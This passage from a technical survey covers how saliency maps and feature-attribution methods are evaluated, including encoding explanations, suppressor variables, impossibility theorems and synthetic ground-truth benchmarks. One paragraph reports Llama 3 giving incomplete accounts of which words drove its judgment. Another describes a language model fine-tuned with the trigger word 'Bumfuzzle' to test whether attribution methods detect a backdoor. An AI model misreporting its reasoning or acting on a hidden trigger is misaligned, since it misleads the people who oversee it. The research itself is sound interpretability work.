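A better test is EVAL-X, from *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021). It uses an evaluator network trained on inputs with gaps chosen at random, independently of the input. The evaluator therefore cannot learn any method's code and has to predict the label from the values alone. Puli and colleagues prove that an explanation with the best possible EVAL-X score is never encoding. In practice, though, people want short explanations, which may be unable to reach that score. In the coin example, with only one coin allowed, the encoding method still scores higher than a non-encoding method that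 always shows $c$. The encoding method has an average log-probability of −0.44 for the correct label, while the other method gets −0.69, the value for pure guessing.

A method can also be designed to exploit the evaluator. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) tests one that selects words typical of the classifier's predicted label, without otherwise consulting the classifier. The paper counts this encoding of the label as detected if its EVAL-X scores fall more than 10% below the corresponding ordinary scores. They did not fall that far for explanations of 10 to 100 tokens, so EVAL-X failed to detect the encoding.

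Puli and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty for the information that the selection carries beyond the values:

$$\mathrm{STRIPE\text{-}X} = \mathrm{EVAL\text{-}X} - \alpha\, \mathbb{E}\big[ I(E_v ; y \mid x_v = a) \big]$$

Given any encoding explanation and any non-encoding one, the new score ranks the non-encoding one higher if $\alpha$ is large enough. With $\alpha$ set to 20, the score was tested on images in which a colour determines which of two animal photographs supplies the label. An explanation that always showed the same photograph scored −0.61. One that showed the photograph that supplied the label, but hid the colour, scored −0.41 on EVAL-X and −0.87 on the new score. REAL-X, an existing method that learns what to select, made this same encoding choice on every image when it had to pick one patch.

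Puli and colleagues also asked Llama 3, a large language model, to judge the sentiment of short film reviews and list every word it had based its judgment on. Each review gave one adjective for the writer's day and another for the film, and some ended with an instruction to swap the adjectives. On more than 70% of the reviews, the model listed the adjective that actually described the film but left out the closing sentence that determined which one it was. The score was −2.78, far below the −0.69 threshold that marks an explanation as encoding in this task. However, estimating the penalty requires training additional models, and Puli and colleagues warn that errors in these estimates can make a non-encoding explanation look like an encoding one.

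### Reviewing and testing the scores themselves

Many other scores exist. Dembinsky and colleagues sort the metrics from their 362 publications into 41 groups of similar ones, leaving out studies with human participants. They classify each group by the type of explanation it applies to, the context the evaluation needs and which of seven qualities it is meant to measure: parsimony, plausibility, coverage, fidelity, continuity, consistency and efficiency. Earlier reviews used other lists and often other names for the same quality. The catalogue makes it easier to see when two papers have measured different things and called both "quality", but including a metric does not mean that it works.

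Fresz and colleagues, following earlier work by Tomsett and colleagues, borrow a way of checking metrics from psychological testing, where nobody can observe intelligence or anxiety directly either. Psychologists distinguish reliability, which is the consistency of a test's results, from validity, which is whether it measures what it is supposed to measure. In the first of two checks, each image plays the part of a rater who ranks the explanation methods according to the metric. Krippendorff's alpha measures how far these raters agree:

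$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means that the methods rank in the same order on every image, and a value near 0 means that the rankings are close to random. When alpha is low, a method's scoring best on one set of images is weak evidence that it will score best on the next. The second check tests whether the same images score poorly on a metric regardless of which explanation method produced the maps.

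A low alpha is a good reason to distrust a metric, but a high alpha does not show that the metric is valid. A metric that simply gave blurrier maps higher scores could rank the methods in the same order on every image and so have an alpha close to 1. Finding this fault would require testing the metric on a model for which the correct map is already known.

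## Theory: when a single right explanation exists

Testing a metric on a known model assumes that the model has one correct saliency map for each prediction. But some models have several defensible maps for the same prediction, even when the whole model can be written in one line.

### Redundancy and interaction

Let $f(x_1, x_2) = \max(x_1, x_2)$, let both inputs be 1, and let removing an input mean setting it to 0. The output is 1. If we remove either input, the other keeps the output at 1, so single removal gives both a score of 0. Yet removing both lowers the output to 0, so together they clearly mattered. The Shapley value averages over the two orders in which one can add the inputs. Whichever comes first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing:

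$$\phi_1 = \phi_2 = \tfrac12 (1 - 0) + \tfrac12 (1 - 1) = \tfrac12$$

AND outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. Removing either input then lowers the output from 1 to 0, so single removal gives each a score of 1, and the scores add up to twice the output. In the Shapley calculation, the input added first contributes 0 and the other contributes 1, so averaging over both orders again gives each input ½.

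XOR outputs 1 when its inputs differ, so at (1, 1) its output is 0. Removing either input raises the output to 1, so each input has a single-removal score of −1. In the Shapley calculation, the first input added raises the output by 1 and the second lowers it by 1, so each input's average over the two orders is 0.

| Function at (1, 1) | Output | Single removal | Shapley values | Smallest sets that settle the output |
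|---|---|---|---|---|
| max | 1 | 0, 0 | ½, ½ | {x₁} or {x₂} |
| AND | 1 | 1, 1 | ½, ½ | {x₁, x₂} |
| XOR | 0 | −1, −1 | 0, 0 | {x₁, x₂} |

All these scores are calculated correctly, but the Shapley values for max and AND are identical, so (½, ½) doesn't show whether one input would have been enough. For XOR, both values are zero, although changing either input flips the output. These zeros depend on the baseline. Replacing removed inputs with fair coin flips instead of 0 gives each XOR input −¼.

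The last column follows *Saliency Methods are Encoders* (Schwenke and Atzmueller, 2024), which defines the reference answer as a collection of sets instead of a list of numbers. Each set is a smallest group of inputs that determines the output. The paper defines a three-input XOR as true when exactly one input is 1, so at (1, 1, 1) any two of the ones are enough to make the output false, and there are three valid sets. If an annotation listed only one of them, two equally good maps would be scored as wrong.

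### Suppressor variables

A different difficulty arises when an input helps the model but has no statistical relation to the label. Suppose one sensor measures a signal $z$, which is −1 or 1 and is also the label, but picks up noise $d$. Another sensor records only the noise:

$$x_1 = z + d, \qquad x_2 = d$$

The best model is $x_1 - x_2$, which recovers $z$ exactly. On its own, $x_2$ predicts the label no better than chance. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable because the model uses it to suppress noise in another input.

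Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out what common explanation methods do in a more general case. The noise in the two inputs has correlation $c$ and standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$, and the weights of the best linear classifier have the ratio

$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -\frac{c\, s_1}{s_2}$$

Whenever $c$ is not zero, gradients, Integrated Gradients, LIME and SHAP all give $x_2$ a nonzero score. Looking only at the top-ranked input does not help, since the weight on $x_2$ can be more than twice the weight on $x_1$. A few methods give $x_2$ a score of exactly zero. One of them, Pattern, scores each input by its covariance with the model's output, so it uses the data as well as the model. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) extends this approach to non-linear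 models.

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, argue that a map should not mark $x_2$. They require what they call the statistical association property:

$$x_j \text{ marked as important} \;\Rightarrow\; x_j \not\perp y$$

In words, a method may mark an input only if that input, taken alone, is associated with the label $y$. They require this because of how people use the maps. Suppose a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age, and blood pressure rises with age. A good model will use age to correct the blood pressure reading, and a doctor who sees age marked may wrongly conclude that age predicts the disease. Similarly, a hiring model may give weight to a protected attribute to remove its influence from other inputs. They add that removal tests cannot expose the problem, because deleting $x_2$ makes the model less accurate, so a method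 that marks $x_2$ looks faithful.

The reply is that a faithful map has to mark $x_2$, because the model relies on it. When $x_1 = 4$ and $x_2 = 3$, the output is 1, and changing only $x_2$ to 5 makes it −1. Both inputs are realistic if the noise can take both values, since the first occurs when $z = 1$ and $d = 3$ and the second when $z = -1$ and $d = 5$. An engineer whose map gave $x_2$ a score of zero might conclude that the noise sensor could fail without harm. Haufe and colleagues observe that the output $x_1 - x_2$ is statistically independent of $x_2$, and they question whether the model "uses" it at all. But that independence holds because a change in the noise reaches both sensors and cancels out, whereas reliance concerns the effect of changing $x_2$ while $x_1$ stays the same.

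*True to the Model or True to the Data?* reports two experiments, one supporting each side. In the first, a model predicted whether borrowers would default, and the researchers replaced each applicant's highest-ranked features with average values. The predicted risk fell faster when the ranking came from the version of SHAP that ignores correlations between features and credits only those the model uses. This version suits a loan applicant, who needs to know how the model behaves. In the second, the researchers simulated a drug response from 40 of 1,000 genes. The version of SHAP that accounts for correlations found more of the 40, which suits a biologist who needs to know which genes affect the response. Haufe and colleagues themselves accept that a developer who wants to delete unused inputs needs to know which ones the model uses, and that no single map can serve every user.

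Their property also has trouble with XOR. If the label is the XOR of two fair coin flips, each flip alone is independent of the label, so the property forbids marking either, although the two together determine the label. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) uses XOR to show that the best predictor can depend on a feature that is independent of the label. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) distinguishes whether a feature is informative by itself from whether it adds information once other features are known, and no single importance score can measure both.

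Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, accept that looking at one feature at a time is not enough and try to repair the idea with causal knowledge. In their example, a patient eats breakfast before a diabetes test, and the glucose reading is

$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + U$$

where $C$ is the carbohydrate intake, $Y$ is 1 for a patient with diabetes and $U$ is random noise. Breakfast does not affect who has diabetes, but it changes the meaning of the reading. With their numbers, a reading of 129 implies a 99% probability of diabetes if $C = 20$ and far less than 1% if $C = 100$. Ordinary Shapley values therefore count a large breakfast as evidence against diabetes, which a careless reader could take for medical advice. Their modified version, cc-Shapley, treats the other features as if someone had set them deliberately. Breakfast then scores zero, its help in reading $G$ counts towards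 $G$, and features that matter only in combination can still get credit. The calculation needs a known causal graph, though, and it describes how features relate to the label, which may differ from what a trained network computes.

Someone auditing a model risks treating every marked suppressor as a fault. *Feature salience* (2026) notes that a model that uses a watermark only to remove unwanted variation need not lose accuracy on images without the watermark. Changing such a model to ignore the watermark could make it worse for no benefit.

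### What scores that add up cannot reveal

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask what a user can infer from a correctly computed score. Their theorems cover methods with two properties. One is completeness, as in Integrated Gradients, but with the output averaged over a baseline distribution $\mu$ instead of taken at a single baseline:

$$\sum_j e_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu} f(X)$$

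The other is linearity, which means that if the model is a sum of one-variable functions, each variable's score depends only on that variable's function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

Models with a single input $x$ can show the difficulty. Suppose the baseline is 0, the input is 2, and three models each output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input. The first model's output rises to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays flat, the second's rises steadily throughout, and the third's rises to 2 at $x = 1$ and then falls to 1. Completeness requires a score of 1 for all three, even though a small increase in $x$ from 2 leaves the first model's output unchanged, raises the second's and lowers the third's.

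The general theorem needs two assumptions. The feature must be able to vary within some interval around its present value, and the baseline must put some probability outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest near the input with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition. Now suppose a user wants to decide between two local behaviours, such as "rising" and "falling", from the score alone. For every decision rule,

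$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

where specificity and sensitivity are the guaranteed probabilities of recognising one behaviour and the other. A coin toss achieves ½ for each, and no rule based on the score can guarantee a better trade-off. The proof constructs, for any local behaviour and any desired score, a model that has both. So a positive score does not imply that raising the feature raises the output, and a zero score does not imply that the model ignores the feature.

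This is a worst-case guarantee, and the methods might do better on real networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also considered random models of the form $ax^n - x$. For suitable baselines, the sign of a complete and linear score disagreed with the direction of the slope in 25% to 50% of cases. They then trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether the explanations could show if raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images. We can infer little from the image result about the usual use of heat maps, because the researchers changed one pixel at a time and people normally look at regions.

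The theorem is narrower than Sarpong and Commey's summary of it, which says that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. For small enough changes the gradient is perfectly reliable, and on linear models most methods work. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend skipping the scores and querying the model many times with altered inputs, though in network traffic those inputs would have to obey the protocol's rules. The theorem also allows a reference answer, because the model's behaviour near the input is definite and measurable. It limits only how much of that behaviour a complete and linear score reveals.

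*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) also criticizes the usual axioms, including completeness and linearity, because methods that satisfy them tend to produce similar scores. Agreement between two such methods is therefore weak evidence that either is right.

### When a known reference misleads

Researchers often avoid these questions by constructing data in which they know what determines the label. *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (Faber et al., 2021) examines this practice for graph neural networks, which classify graphs or single nodes within them. Benchmarks for these networks typically attach a small pattern, called a motif, to a larger graph and treat the motif as the correct explanation. A popular motif is the "house", five nodes that form a triangle on top of a square.

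A network may need only part of the motif. For example, if the house contains the only triangle in the graph, detecting a triangle is enough to recognise the house. If the network uses only the triangle, a perfectly faithful map marks three of the house's five nodes and gets a recall of 0.6. To prevent this, a benchmark has to make every part of the motif necessary, for instance by including incomplete houses with the opposite label.

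Alternatively, an evaluation can list every valid answer. Agarwal, Queen and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks*, compute the intersection over union of the map with each valid reference and keep the highest value. In a dataset of molecules that cause mutations, for example, carbon rings with either of two chemical groups are valid references. This rule does not penalise a map for marking one valid answer rather than another. But if the network responds to only one of the groups, a map that marks the other would still get full credit.

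The reference explanation can also be so easy to find that a method can identify it without using the classifier. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), which summarises Faber and colleagues' objections, gives the example of marking the nodes nearest to the one being classified. Personalised PageRank, which ranks nodes by how often a random walk from a starting node visits them, may also succeed. A sound benchmark includes such rules as controls and places the evidence where they fail to find it.

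A network that often misclassifies graphs has probably not learned to use the motif, so an explanation method that describes the network correctly loses points. The benchmark therefore needs a highly accurate network. It also needs a check that changing the motif changes the network's output, because accuracy alone does not show that the network uses the motif.

Even an accurate network may use no positive evidence for one of its classes. *DT+GNN* (2022) describes a network trained to classify graphs by whether they contained a house or a cycle. It learned to recognise houses and classified everything else as a cycle. The designers' reference explanation for a graph with a cycle was the cycle itself, but the network did not detect cycles. Adding a third class of graphs with neither pattern would force it to recognise both.

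### Equally accurate models

These precautions reduce the more general problem that data rarely determine a unique model. Suppose two binary features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, both equal the label in every training and test example. The models $x_1$, $x_2$ and $(x_1 + x_2)/2$ then all output the correct label on every example. They differ only on inputs that never occur, such as (1, 0), where they output 1, 0 and ½ respectively. A reference answer derived from the data cannot be right for all three models. A test restricted to realistic inputs cannot distinguish them either, because the two features are equal in every such input.

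When the correlation is strong but imperfect, there is a right answer about which feature a model relies on, and it may depend on the training procedure. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* compares two ways of fitting a linear model to correlated genes. Lasso, which favours models with few nonzero weights, tends to pick a few genes from a correlated group, while elastic net spreads the weight over the group. One could not tell which model had been trained from a list of the genes that affect the label.

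*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) formalizes this as a theorem, with a proof checked in the proof assistant Lean. No ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete if equally good models rank two features in opposite orders. Completeness here means that the ranking orders every pair of features, which is unrelated to scores adding up. A faithful ranking has to put $x_1$ above $x_2$ for one model and below it for the other, but a stable ranking has to be the same for both. The conflict can be avoided by leaving the two features tied, or by giving up stability and explaining each model separately. Evaluating the saliency map of one trained network involves explaining only that model, so the theorem does not make the task impossible. However, it does mean that a reference answer for one network may be wrong for the same architecture retrained on the same data.

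### Conditions for a unique answer

A reference answer about reliance must therefore be defined for one trained model, one input and one output score. It must also specify which changes to the input count and what replaces a removed part, and these rules must allow each part to change separately. Anyone with access to the model can then check the effect of any permitted change.

Turning those effects into one number per part is straightforward only if the parts do not interact. If the model is a sum of one-variable functions, $f(x) = \sum_j f_j(x_j)$, and every method uses the same fixed baseline $x'$, then single removal, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients all give

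$$e_j = f_j(x_j) - f_j(x'_j)$$

The suppressor model $x_1 - x_2$ has this form, so its map is unique for a given baseline. The dispute is over whether users need that map. When features interact, as in max or AND, evaluators have to either choose a rule for dividing the credit or accept every smallest sufficient set of features as correct.

The rule that generated the labels can serve as a reference for explanations of a trained network if the network agrees with the rule on every permitted input, including combinations that break the correlations in the original data. Schwenke and Atzmueller can check this because their smallest datasets have only 256 possible inputs. Researchers can't test every possible photograph or piece of source code, so they have to change selected parts and infer how the network would behave on other inputs.

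The most certain ground truth is that a feature the model never receives should get a score of zero. The model cannot rely on that feature, whatever the baseline or rule for dividing credit. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* describes a linear model that predicts death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. The version of SHAP that accounts for correlations between features gave body mass index a nonzero score anyway.

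## Experiments on synthetic data and hand-built models

Researchers can establish ground truth by writing the model by hand, so that they know how it uses its input. They can also train a network on artificial data, which gives a more realistic model but leaves some doubt about what the network learned. A third option is to remove parts of a generated input and measure how the trained network's output changes.

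### Models written by hand

In *Evaluating local explanation methods on ground truth*, Guidotti (2021) generates transparent classifiers, so the reason for every decision is known in advance. According to Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, these classifiers are systems of rules. In a rule such as "class 1 if $x_1 > 5$ and $x_3 < 2$", the relevant features are explicit. But a rule has no gradients or neurons, so the test suits only methods that need just a model's inputs and outputs, such as LIME and SHAP.

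*XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) avoids this restriction by setting the weights of small neural networks by hand. The approach is modelled on unit tests in software engineering, which check one behaviour of a program at a time. In one network, a categorical feature can cancel the effect of a continuous one. A medical model might behave like this if a normal temperature lowered the predicted risk, except in patients who had just taken a fever-reducing drug.

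The reference score of a feature is the change in output when that feature is set to a baseline value, usually zero. Most of the networks have ten input features. Lee and colleagues explained 1,000 test inputs for each network, using five random versions of every network. The methods included input×gradient, which multiplies each input value by its gradient, and two ways of estimating Shapley values. Shapley sampling adds features in random orders, while KernelSHAP fits a linear model. The table shows the mean squared error between each method's scores and the reference scores, where zero is a perfect match.

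| Designed behaviour | DeepLIFT | Integrated Gradients | Input×gradient | Shapley sampling | KernelSHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of the features | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| One feature cancels another | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0.055 | 0.470 | 0.179 |
| One feature sets another's weight | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.073 | 0.128 | 0.099 |
| A value of zero changes the output | 0.000 | 0.000 | 11.899 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
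| AND | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.094 | 0.010 | 0.355 | 0.064 |
| OR | 0.000 | 0.000 | 3.287 | 0.010 | 0.352 | 0.064 |
| Some features never affect the class probabilities | 62.915 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

All methods handle the weighted sum. In the cancellation test, the conflict between the two features pushes hidden neurons into the flat part of the ReLU, where the gradient is zero, so the three gradient-based methods give both features a score of zero, although each has a large effect that the other offsets.

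Some of the other errors come from the choice of reference. Suppose a continuous feature $x = 2$ has weight 3 when a categorical feature $c$ is 1, and weight 1 when $c$ is 0. With $c = 1$, the output is 6. Lee and colleagues' formula adds $c$ first, which changes nothing while $x$ is still zero, and then credits $x$ with all 6. The Shapley value also considers the opposite order, in which $x$ contributes 2 and $c$ contributes 4. Averaging the two orders gives 4 for $x$ and 2 for $c$, so even an exact Shapley value counts as wrong. In the cancellation test, the formula adds the continuous feature first. Either order is defensible, but Shapley sampling averages over both and so cannot reach zero error in either test. Its errors of 0.073 and 0.055 therefore do not show a fault in the method.

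The test with a meaningful zero has a related problem. Lee and colleagues argue that a heart rate of zero matters to a medical prediction and should get a nonzero score. But their reference formula replaces the feature with zero, so a feature that is already zero gets a reference score of zero. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline also gives that feature a score of zero, so its perfect result does not show that it can recognise an informative zero.

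In the network in the last row, some features add the same amount to every class's raw score, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, so they should score zero. Lee and colleagues traced DeepLIFT's enormous error there to Captum, a popular software library of explanation methods, which applied a normalisation step at a different point from the one the original DeepLIFT paper recommends. Moving the step to the recommended point reduced the error to zero. A user who didn't know the correct scores might have attributed the nonzero ones to the network rather than to the software.

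Hand-built networks differ greatly from trained ones. To measure some of the consequences, Lee and colleagues trained ordinary networks, with three hidden layers of 100 neurons, on the same tasks. In the cancellation test, the error of Integrated Gradients fell from 0.175 on the hand-built network to 0.060 on the trained ones, while the error of Shapley sampling rose from 0.055 to 0.068, so Integrated Gradients now had the lower error. The researchers suspect that a trained network spreads the conflict over many neurons, so fewer gradients vanish. However, they scored explanations of the trained networks against the designed answers, so a network that learned the task imperfectly would add to the measured error.

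They also fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, to answer any prompt containing the word "Bumfuzzle" with one Chinese character. In the version that did this most reliably, the ratio of the trigger word's score to the total positive score was 1.000 for deleting one word at a time, 0.669 for Shapley sampling, 0.367 for LIME, 0.135 for KernelSHAP and 0.040 for Integrated Gradients. The perfect result is unsurprising because deleting words is the operation that defines the trigger's effect. The failure of Integrated Gradients, whose path from the baseline to the prompt passes through points that correspond to no text, is more informative. In a version that kept more of the model's general abilities, no method exceeded 0.08.

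### Networks trained on generated pictures

*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) uses pictures of coloured blocks, balls and cylinders on a plain grey surface. A network receives a picture and a question, such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", and chooses one of 28 answers. The generator records which object the question concerns, so that object's pixels serve as the ground truth for the explanation. The benchmark has 10,000 pictures, 39,761 simple questions about one object and 100,000 complex questions about comparing, counting or relating objects.

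Arras and colleagues tested the maps only on the simple questions that the network answered correctly, which were 98.2% of them. The table gives the average share of the total score that falls on the target object (mass accuracy) and the share of the highest-ranked pixels that fall on it (rank accuracy).

| Method | Mass accuracy | Rank accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.85 | 0.72 |
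| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| Input×gradient | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 |

Each picture contains three to ten objects. A method that detected objects but ignored the question would put, on average, between a tenth and a third of its object score on the target. Guided backpropagation put 0.72 of its total score on objects and 0.58 on the target, so its maps depended on the question. This is hard to reconcile with the view that guided backpropagation only detects edges.

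Arras and colleagues note that their results contradict the model randomisation tests, which guided backpropagation failed, and ROAR, where guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients did no better than random. They attribute the conflict to those tests altering the model or the data. Their own results are weakened by a different problem, which is that they chose the best variant of each method, and the best of ten ways to combine colour channels, on the benchmark itself. Integrated Gradients reached 0.71 with the average colour as its baseline but only 0.27 with the originally recommended black image, and someone explaining a new network has no reference answer for choosing between them.

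Using the target object's mask as ground truth also assumes that the network relies mainly on that object. Arras and colleagues checked this with questions about colour, which can be answered from the target alone, and the scores hardly changed. But this check uses the saliency maps under test to infer what the network relies on. They could have recoloured the target, and then its neighbours, to see which change altered the network's answer. They acknowledge that the network might judge an object's shape from its shadow, which the mask leaves out.

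Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, make the background harder to exploit. They place a filled or empty circle, square or triangle on a crowded scene from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. The shape's colour, size, rotation and position vary at random, and all six classes share the same set of backgrounds. Four networks, two older convolutional designs and two more recent ones, reached about 99% accuracy on test pictures whose backgrounds did not appear in training, so they cannot have succeeded by memorising scenes.

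This shows that the shape supplies the evidence, but the network may not need all of it. A corner may be enough to distinguish a triangle from a circle. Domeniconi and colleagues score maps by cosine similarity with the whole shape, so a map that evenly marks a quarter of the shape's pixels and nothing else gets 0.5, even if the network uses only that quarter. They also count any credit for the background as an error, although the background visible inside an empty circle is evidence, because filling in the circle would change its class.

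*XAI-Units* includes a similar test in which shapes appear on textured backgrounds. When every shape appeared equally often with every background, about 95% of the Integrated Gradients score fell on the shape for a convolutional network, compared with 68% for a vision transformer, which compares patches from across the image. Lee and colleagues suggest that the transformer tends to focus less on local detail. The lower share might mean that the transformer used the background more or that Integrated Gradients explains transformers less well. A mask of the shape cannot show which explanation is correct.

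### Noise that helps the network

In the datasets of Arras and of Domeniconi, the background is unrelated to the object, but *XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) deliberately connects them. Its 64 by 64 pixel images contain T-shaped and L-shaped figures, each made of four blocks, on a background of noise. One version smooths the noise so that neighbouring pixels have similar noise. The network can then use a pixel next to the figure, called a suppressor variable, to estimate and subtract some of the noise on the figure.

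They built four tasks and combined each with three backgrounds: independent noise, smoothed noise and real photographs.

- In the linear task, the picture contains either a T near the top left or an L near the bottom right.
- The multiplicative task uses the same positions, but the figure scales the background instead of being added to it.
- In the third task, the figures can appear anywhere and in four orientations.
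- In the XOR task, both figures are always present, each either lighter or darker than the background, and the class depends on whether the two match.

In the first two tasks, a missing T is as informative as a visible L, so the reference includes both positions. The XOR task would be a problem for a strict rule that an important pixel must by itself be associated with the label, so Clark and colleagues also accept pixels that determine the label by construction.

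Each dataset has 40,000 images, 90% of them for training. Clark and colleagues trained a linear model, a fully connected network and a convolutional network, and kept the models that reached at least 80% accuracy. They then compared sixteen explanation methods with four controls that do not use the model: two edge detectors, random scores and the image itself. Popular methods often did not significantly outperform the random scores or the edge detectors, and maps for the same task differed greatly between architectures.

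An earlier benchmark, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), had found the same weakness with linear models. Methods that use the covariance between inputs and model output did best there, as expected, because they share with the reference answer the principle that suppressors should score zero. A method that scores poorly on either benchmark marks pixels unrelated to the label, but it may still be faithful to the network, which does rely on suppressors. The comparison with edge detectors is still a serious warning to anyone who uses saliency maps to find the informative part of an image.

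### Logical tasks with every input listed

Schwenke and Atzmueller made the task small enough to list every possible input. Their datasets feed separate small blocks of inputs into an AND, an OR and an XOR gate, and a final AND, OR or XOR gate combines the results. A fourth block of inputs has no effect on the label. With two binary inputs in each block, there are $2^8 = 256$ possible inputs, and with four possible values per input, there are $4^8 = 65{,}536$. They trained convolutional networks and transformers, and focused on the 233 trained models that classified all held-out inputs correctly.

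A needed input should rank above every irrelevant one, but all twelve explanation methods sometimes broke this rule. A wrong ranking does not show whether the error comes from the explanation method or the classifier. If a classifier has perfect accuracy, irrelevant inputs never change its predicted class, but they may still shift the class score a little, and a faithful map of the score would include that shift.

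They next tested for encoding, where the choice of which inputs to keep reveals the label. They kept only the inputs whose saliency score exceeded a threshold, masked the others and trained a new network on the result. The new networks were often more accurate than the remaining values logically allowed, and on the XOR datasets even statistical regularities in those values could not explain the gap. Sometimes the new network assigned different classes to samples whose relevant inputs looked identical after masking, so the information must have come from the pattern in the irrelevant block. Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and KernelSHAP rarely caused this on the simpler datasets, but every method did on the XOR task with four values per input. These results support Puli and colleagues' concern about encoding, using data that has no shapes or textures to complicate the interpretation.

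### Removing one part from a drawn bird

All of these datasets leave some doubt about whether the network uses the features the designer intended. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) measure this directly in *FunnyBirds*. Each of their 50 bird species has its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings on a neutral body. The dataset contains 50,000 training images and 500 test images.

Training removes between zero and five parts at random from each picture in half of the training set, so that the network has already been trained on pictures like those the later removals produce. If the remaining parts fit several species, the network learns to assign those species equal probability.

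In an example with invented numbers, the program draws a complete bird, and the network gives the bird's species a raw class score of 12.0. The program then redraws the scene without the beak, keeping the viewpoint, lighting and background the same, and the score falls to 7.0. The beak's reference score is the difference, 5.0. The program restores the beak, removes the next part and continues until it has tested all five parts.

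To compare a saliency map with these numbers, one adds up the pixel scores inside each part's outline, slightly widened to include the edges:

| Part removed | Class score afterwards | Reference score | Reference rank | Share of the map's score | Map rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beak | 7.0 | 5.0 | 1 | 0.20 | 3 |
| Wings | 9.0 | 3.0 | 2 | 0.35 | 1 |
| Tail | 11.0 | 1.0 | 3 | 0.25 | 2 |
| Feet | 11.5 | 0.5 | 4 | 0.12 | 4 |
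| Eyes | 11.8 | 0.2 | 5 | 0.08 | 5 |

The ranks differ by 2, 1, 1, 0 and 0. Spearman's rank correlation is therefore

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\,(2^2 + 1^2 + 1^2)}{5\,(5^2 - 1)} = 0.7$$

Hesse and colleagues rescale the correlation to $(1 + \rho)/2$, which gives 0.85 here and 0.5 for a random ranking. Summing the map's scores over each part's area favors a large wing over a small eye, and a completely flat map would rank the parts by size.

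Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of network and explanation method. The highest average score on the ranking measure was 0.79, which corresponds to a rank correlation of 0.58, for RISE applied to a vision transformer. RISE covers random areas of the image and records the network's output. Most methods were better at finding the important parts as a group than at ranking them. The convolutional network VGG16 gave the same answer on 92% of images when shown only the parts that Integrated Gradients marked as important. The published overall score for LIME, about 0.3, is misleading because it counts as zeros two measures that Hesse and colleagues consider undefined for LIME.

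Removing one part at a time can miss redundancy, which is the norm in FunnyBirds. The 50 species are a random selection from 2,592 possible combinations of parts, so few of them differ in just one part. A bird should still match only one species about 86% of the time without its tail, which comes in nine kinds, and about 96% of the time without its eyes, which come in three. In those cases, the network is trained to name the same species with or without the part. The class score may still fall when the part is removed, but the drop measures a loss of redundant evidence, and small drops for five parts are hard to rank reliably.

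Hesse and colleagues accept this simplification because most saliency maps also give each part a separate score. But the dataset would allow a more complete ground truth. Five parts can be present or missing in only 32 combinations, and the training includes birds with any number of parts missing. One could render all 32 versions of a test bird, compute exact Shapley values and list every smallest set of parts that is enough to determine the species.

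### Extending removal to silhouettes, time series and tables

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues applied the same approach to three other kinds of data in 2026. They reduced the birds to black-and-white silhouettes, which left 47 distinguishable species. They then turned each silhouette into a time series by following its outline and recording the distance from the centre at every point. To remove a wing from the series, they remove it from the silhouette and trace the outline again, with the centre fixed. For tables, they generated rows with three features between 0 and 1, each in steps of one hundredth, and assigned class 1 when

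$$0.5 \sin\!\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2} x_1\right) + 0.25 \sin\!\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2} x_2\right) + 0.125 \sin\!\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2} x_3\right) > 0.6$$

The classifiers' F1 scores were 0.89 on silhouettes, 0.63 on time series and 0.98 on tables. A weak classifier is acceptable in this design because the reference describes what the model does, including its mistakes, whereas CLEVR-XAI has to exclude wrong answers.

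The main score, similarity, is the total overlap between the map and the reference, with both treated as distributions. A perfect match scores 1. For the silhouettes and time series, a second score measures how well the map separates important places from randomly chosen ones, and chance level is 0.5.

| Method | Silhouettes: similarity | Silhouettes: separation | Time series: similarity | Time series: separation | Tables: similarity |
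|---|---|---|---|---|---|
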